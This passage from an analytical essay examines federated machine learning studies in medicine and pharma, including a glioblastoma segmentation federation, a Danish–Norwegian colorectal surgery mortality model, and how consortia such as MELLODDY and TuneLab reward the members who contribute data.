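| Whole tumour (relevant to radiotherapy) | 0.75 | 16% | 16% |

If these are relative gains, the members' final scores were about 0.80, 0.82 and 0.87. The paper's abstract gives 23% instead of 16% for the whole tumour. The gains at the left-out sites matter because models often struggle at hospitals with different scanners and patients, as *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* notes. For the enhancing tumour, the left-out sites gained little more than half as much as the member sites. Part of the members' gain may therefore have been specific to their own scanners and patients, unless the starting model already did better at the left-out sites.

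All these gains are relative to a model trained on 231 public cases. A hospital deciding whether to join would need to know the gain over a model it could train by itself, which these results do not show.

The federation grew in stages, and an intermediate model trained with 2,471 cases from 35 sites was already much better than the starting model. The full federation had more than twice as many cases, including those of two of the largest sites, but its model was not significantly better than the intermediate one on 154 cases from the left-out sites. Pati and colleagues point to diminishing returns, and note that the intermediate model's outlines were already within the range of variation between experts' outlines. The test may also have missed some of the benefit, because a hospital with unusual patients would improve the score only if the test included similar patients.

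Four sites with over 200 cases each also trained the starting model further on their own data. The four models combined did not differ significantly from the federated one. Pati and colleagues conclude that even large sites can benefit from collaboration, but combining four hospitals' models is itself collaboration. Comparing each hospital's own model with the federated one would have tested this more directly. The four models may also have retained some variety from the starting model, which was trained on data from 16 sites.

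One member, Site 48, supplied 46 cases with faulty outlines. The shared model kept scoring poorly on the site's cases, but the federation's average score kept rising, probably because the site was small. A hospital with correct outlines but very unusual tumours could produce the same low scores. The researchers could recognise the errors because they had seen a small sample of the site's scans. They call for a general way to measure the quantity and quality of what each site contributes.

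### Denmark and Norway

Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues, in *Insights on Developing a Federated Machine Learning Prediction Model*, used registry data from Denmark and Norway to predict which patients would die within a year of surgery for colorectal cancer. After converting both registries to a common format, they trained a logistic regression for each country and a federated one for both. Unlike the glioblastoma study, this one compared the federated model with the single-country models. The gap in the table is the difference between a model's two AUCs.

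| Model | AUC, Danish patients | AUC, Norwegian patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated | 0.805 (0.789–0.822) | 0.791 (0.763–0.816) | 0.014 |
| Danish | 0.806 (0.789–0.823) | 0.791 (0.764–0.815) | 0.015 |
| Norwegian | 0.784 (0.766–0.801) | 0.802 (0.777–0.827) | 0.018 |

The federated model was not clearly better in either country than that country's own model. It scored 0.011 lower than the Norwegian model on Norwegian patients and 0.021 higher on Danish patients, but the intervals overlap so much that these differences could be chance. A Norwegian hospital that treats only Norwegians would have no reason to prefer the federated model.

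Wiqvist and colleagues emphasise that the federated model generalises better, because its scores in the two countries are closer together. But the gap between the Danish model's scores is only 0.001 larger. The gaps differ more on their second measure, relative precision-recall, where they are 0.14 for the federated model, 0.24 for the Danish and 0.40 for the Norwegian. A small gap is also not an advantage in itself, since a model that scored equally badly in both countries would have no gap.

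Denmark probably supplied most of the data. The intervals for Danish patients are narrower, which suggests two to three times as many deaths in the Danish test set. If the training sets had similar proportions, the federated model would mostly reflect the Danish patients. Its scores are almost identical to the Danish model's.

The lack of improvement on local data fits the earlier theory. A logistic regression has few parameters, and a national registry may have enough patients to estimate them well, so more similar patients would add little. A hospital that sees a handful of glioblastoma cases a year has far more to gain from partners. The Danish and Norwegian study had no external validation, and because the two countries have similar health systems, it is not a strong test of whether complementary data helps.

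### What members receive in return

None of these groups has described paying its members according to a contribution score. Their rewards range from equal access for everyone to a trade in which one company keeps control of the models.

The glioblastoma researchers released their model publicly, so the hospital with the faulty outlines and hospitals that supplied nothing got the same model as the largest cancer centres. Free-riding was apparently not a concern among sites that trusted one another.

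*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* reports that MELLODDY had a European grant from the Innovative Medicines Initiative and that every company benefited from the shared trunk. Andrew Buchanan, a former principal scientist at AstraZeneca, told Amsen that companies that put in a lot of data did not get much out, while those that put in little got more. *Gaps in AI-Driven Pharmacokinetic Property Prediction for Early Drug Development*, a review, reports that large contributors benefited too. Both accounts can be true, because pooling can help every company while helping small contributors more. For example, if error were inversely proportional to the number of records, pooling 5 million records with 1 million would cut the larger company's error by a sixth and the smaller one's by five sixths. Buchanan's complaint is about the volume of data, but equal access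 would also give a small company no extra reward for contributing rare kinds of molecules.

Members of the AISB Network choose which projects to join, and only those that take part in a project receive the resulting model and own its weights. This prevents the simplest kind of free-riding. The companies in the OpenFold3 project also supplied several thousand structures each and used the same number of GPUs, much like the equal-quantity rule that Kuo and colleagues heard about in their interviews. Amsen reported that the training would improve the public tool for everyone, but under Apheris' terms the model goes to the participants, and according to the Nature article there were no plans to release it more widely.

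Eli Lilly's TuneLab works more like barter. Other companies get access to some of Lilly's models and in return let Lilly train those models on their data. More than 600 companies applied, and Lilly had accepted about 50 by April 2026, after interviews to assess their scientific rigour and fit. An interviewer can recognise that an applicant has unusual data, but a price per record doesn't account for it. However, Lilly decides what counts as useful, and every partner makes the same kind of exchange.

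Grants can also cover the cost of taking part. ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform* describes seven hospitals testing DataTools4Heart, a platform with funding from the EU's Horizon Europe programme. Testing with real patient records began in 2026, and the project has not yet reported how well its models perform. Such grants can bring in a hospital with few but rare cases, though they don't pay more for those cases.

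Some groups create the data they lack instead of looking for a partner that already has them. Ginkgo Datapoints is producing new antibody measurements for a consortium it leads with Apheris, according to Business Wire. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, told Amsen that the bottleneck is the diversity of the data and that it may be better to generate new data together and make them public. AstraZeneca is part of Ligand-AI, a project that is generating and publishing shared data on how proteins interact with small molecules. Such projects can choose which gaps to fill, whereas a federation depends on what its members have already measured.

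### Why the gains are hard to trace to particular members

Members of a real federation differ in several ways at once. For example, the four largest sites in the glioblastoma study had more cases than the others, but they were also specialised cancer centres with research groups experienced in computational analysis. If their scans proved especially useful, the reason could be the number of cases, the quality of the tumour outlines or the mix of patients, and comparing them with the other sites could not separate these explanations.

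Retraining without one member would measure that member's marginal contribution, but groups rarely publish such results. Compute is one obstacle, since the OpenFold3 project used 80 GPUs for close to a month and leaving out each of the five companies in turn would take five more runs of similar length. Companies may also be reluctant to reveal whose data matter most, since that would strengthen one member's position in the next negotiation. The test would take much less compute with removable modules like FlexOlmo's. Cui and colleagues could work out which of the ten eICU hospitals needed which others because those hospitals' records were already in one research database.

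Even a leave-one-out test would mix the effect of how much data a hospital has with the effect of how different that data is, because removing the hospital also shrinks the training set. For a hospital with 500 cases, a control could instead remove 500 random cases from the other members. If the model lost much more accuracy without the hospital than without the random cases, the hospital's data would be unusually valuable per case.

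Published cases are also a selected group. Apheris sells the technology whose results it reports, and organisations that expected to lose by joining probably stayed out. Kuo and colleagues found that projects also often fail during negotiations, so a clinic whose rare data made it hard to agree on terms would not appear in any of these studies.
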